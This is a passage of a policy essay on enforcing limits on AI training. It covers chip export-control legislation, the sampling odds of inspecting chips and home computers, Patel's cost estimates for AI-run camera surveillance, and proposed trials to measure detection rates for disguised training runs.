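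Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it would not give anyone the power to shut chips down. The CAIS Action Fund's campaign page *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only prevents officials from reading the bill as requiring one. The bill also doesn't require chips to log their training runs. It would help enforce export controls, but a pause on large training runs would need another law.

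AI companies may want a way to pace the automation of AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for doing so.

### When a home computer is enough

All these methods depend on AI chips being different from the chips in ordinary devices. Shavit deliberately excludes personal computers and considers monitoring people's use of them "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". According to the sampling table, if a dangerous project needed only one home machine, inspectors would have to check 95% of the world's home machines to have a 95% chance of finding it.

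Astral Codex Ten argues that this is a distant problem. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. The largest successful training run over scattered machines was only about 0.1% the scale of a frontier run, and it used proper AI chips. Under Plan A, governments would act only if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s. They could then limit and tax consumer chips, or have makers redesign the chips so they could not train AI.

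But that estimate is for matching the frontier. The share of the world's devices needed to reach a fixed ability would shrink as the compute required falls. If that compute fell threefold each year, 5 to 10% would become 0.2 to 0.4% after three years. Plan A might speed this up, because it would make companies publish the research behind their models. Publishing would spread power among more companies and countries, as intended, but it would also give every hidden project the best available algorithms. A limit that triggers when hardware production doubles would miss a danger that came from better algorithms on the same hardware.

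A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, raised a second problem. The commenter built a home computer in 2016 from old server parts that had become cheap, and expects today's data-centre chips to end up in homes the same way. The commenter could accept restrictions on hardware too powerful to run at home, provided the limit rose as technology advanced. But a rising limit would restrict only frontier hardware, so a government worried about one fixed ability would have to keep the limit where it was, and would eventually have to register hobbyists.

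Redesigning consumer chips to be useless for AI would cost little per device and, unlike monitoring their owners, would require no reporting. But as several readers objected, graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplying tables of numbers, so such chips might also be poor at games, video editing or science. Others replied that AI chips are specialised enough for a rule to separate them from the rest. That is a good reply while dangerous training needs thousands of linked chips, because makers can restrict how well consumer chips work together. Once one chip is enough, those restrictions no longer help, and the chip itself would have to detect forbidden computations, which its owner could disguise.

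### Cheap surveillance

The remaining option is to watch people, the outcome critics of AI restrictions predict. Recording all eight billion people with wearable devices would cost around $1.1 trillion a year, based on Bostrom's 2019 estimate of $140 per person. Software would do most of the watching and pass only suspicious recordings to human officers.

The software has become far cheaper since then. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates the cost of having AI watch every security camera in the United States. He assumes there are 100 million cameras and that an AI model processes one frame from each every ten seconds. A frame takes about 1,000 tokens, the units of text or image that a model processes, and open models charge about 10 cents per million tokens. The cost is about $315 per camera a year, or roughly $30 billion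 in total. Patel expects the price of a given ability to keep falling tenfold a year, which would reduce the total to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two, or less than a dollar per American.

The figure covers only the AI's reading of the images, not collecting them from millions of private owners, storing them, or sending someone to investigate. One frame every ten seconds would also miss a great deal. Even so, processing used to be the obstacle, because no agency had enough staff to watch every feed. Patel's estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 for that obstacle to last more than about two extra years.

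Cameras can't show what a home computer is calculating, so enforcing a ban on home training would take something else, such as monitoring software on every computer, which could be even cheaper than cameras. The number of people is nearly fixed and the price of watching each one keeps falling, so the money cost of universal monitoring would peak and then fall. In this narrow sense, the critics would be wrong that enforcement must keep getting more expensive.

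Even if the software wrongly flagged each person only once in ten years, officers would have about 2.2 million false alarms to deal with every day. More AI could sift those alarms and save the officers time, but innocent people would still face unexplained automated accusations. Cheap monitoring also doesn't guarantee prevention. According to Astral Codex Ten, about a dozen OpenAI staff discussed whether to alert the authorities about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. The company banned the user's account but decided not to contact the authorities.

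Patel is more concerned about who would control such a system. In 2026 the Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Patel treats this as a sign of how hard a government will press a company that resists it. He also cites the National Security Agency, which read a law about records "relevant" to an investigation as permission to collect every American's phone records. A regulator with power over "catastrophic risk" or "threats to national security" could interpret those terms just as broadly. He thinks the spread of AI does not protect anyone from this, because a government that the leading companies refuse can run an open model instead.

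As monitoring gets cheaper, public spending on it falls, but the loss of privacy does not. The chance of abuse probably grows, since cost used to be one of the things that held governments back. Patel would prefer to ban specific destructive acts and to limit by law how governments themselves use AI. He admits that he does not know how to write AI regulation that a future government could not exploit.

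Alexander replies that registering data centres is nothing like this, and that Americans already accept banks reporting suspicious payments. He is right as long as the rule covers only data-centre chips. But his comparison with Xanax partly undercuts his point, because pharmacies enter each patient's purchase in a database that every doctor in the state can read. Drug regulation extends beyond factories because the drugs end up with individuals. Chip regulation can be limited to data centres only while the dangerous chips stay there.

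A government might still choose universal monitoring if it feared even one undetected project enough. It could probably afford the system, but it would have to decide whether something that powerful, under its own control or a later government's, was less dangerous than the projects it was meant to find.

### Trials that would narrow the disagreement

The chance that a check reveals a forbidden run, q, can be measured now. A cloud company could lend a few thousand chips to two teams, one of which would run a disguised training job on some of them while the other inspected a random sample. The number of checks the trial needs can be calculated in the same way as the sample size for inspections. If inspectors examined 60 chips from disguised runs and recognised every one, they could be 95% confident that they would miss no more than 5%. With 300 successes, the limit would fall to 1%. The trial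 would also measure false alarms and the hours each check takes. The disguising team should include people as skilled as a state's hackers, because catching amateurs would be little evidence that the check would work under a treaty.

Location checks need a different trial. Nvidia or an independent organisation could move a few hundred of the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers, without warning the people who read its alerts, and record how many of the moved chips those people noticed and how soon. The testers could also leave some chips offline and record the cost of tracing each one. Such trials would fit in the testing period that CSET recommends before the government settles on one method.

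The other missing number, m, has to be measured separately for each dangerous ability. A government institute could pay a skilled team to reach one ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws at a set level, using only published methods and as little compute as possible. Repeating the exercise every year would show how fast m falls. The team should both train a model from scratch and fine-tune a published one, because the compute needed could differ greatly. If training from scratch took 1,000 chips and fine-tuning took 1% of the compute, fine-tuning would need 10 chips for the same length of time, and inspectors would have to check about 26% of all chips to catch it, instead of 0.3%.

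For some abilities, m may already be too low for any inspection lottery to work. Training AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations, which a single H100 can do in little more than a day. If the chip saved a snapshot every ten days, it would have only about an 11% chance of keeping any trace of the run. If a biological model of that size turned out to be dangerous, a government that inspected every AI chip in the world would probably still miss the training run.
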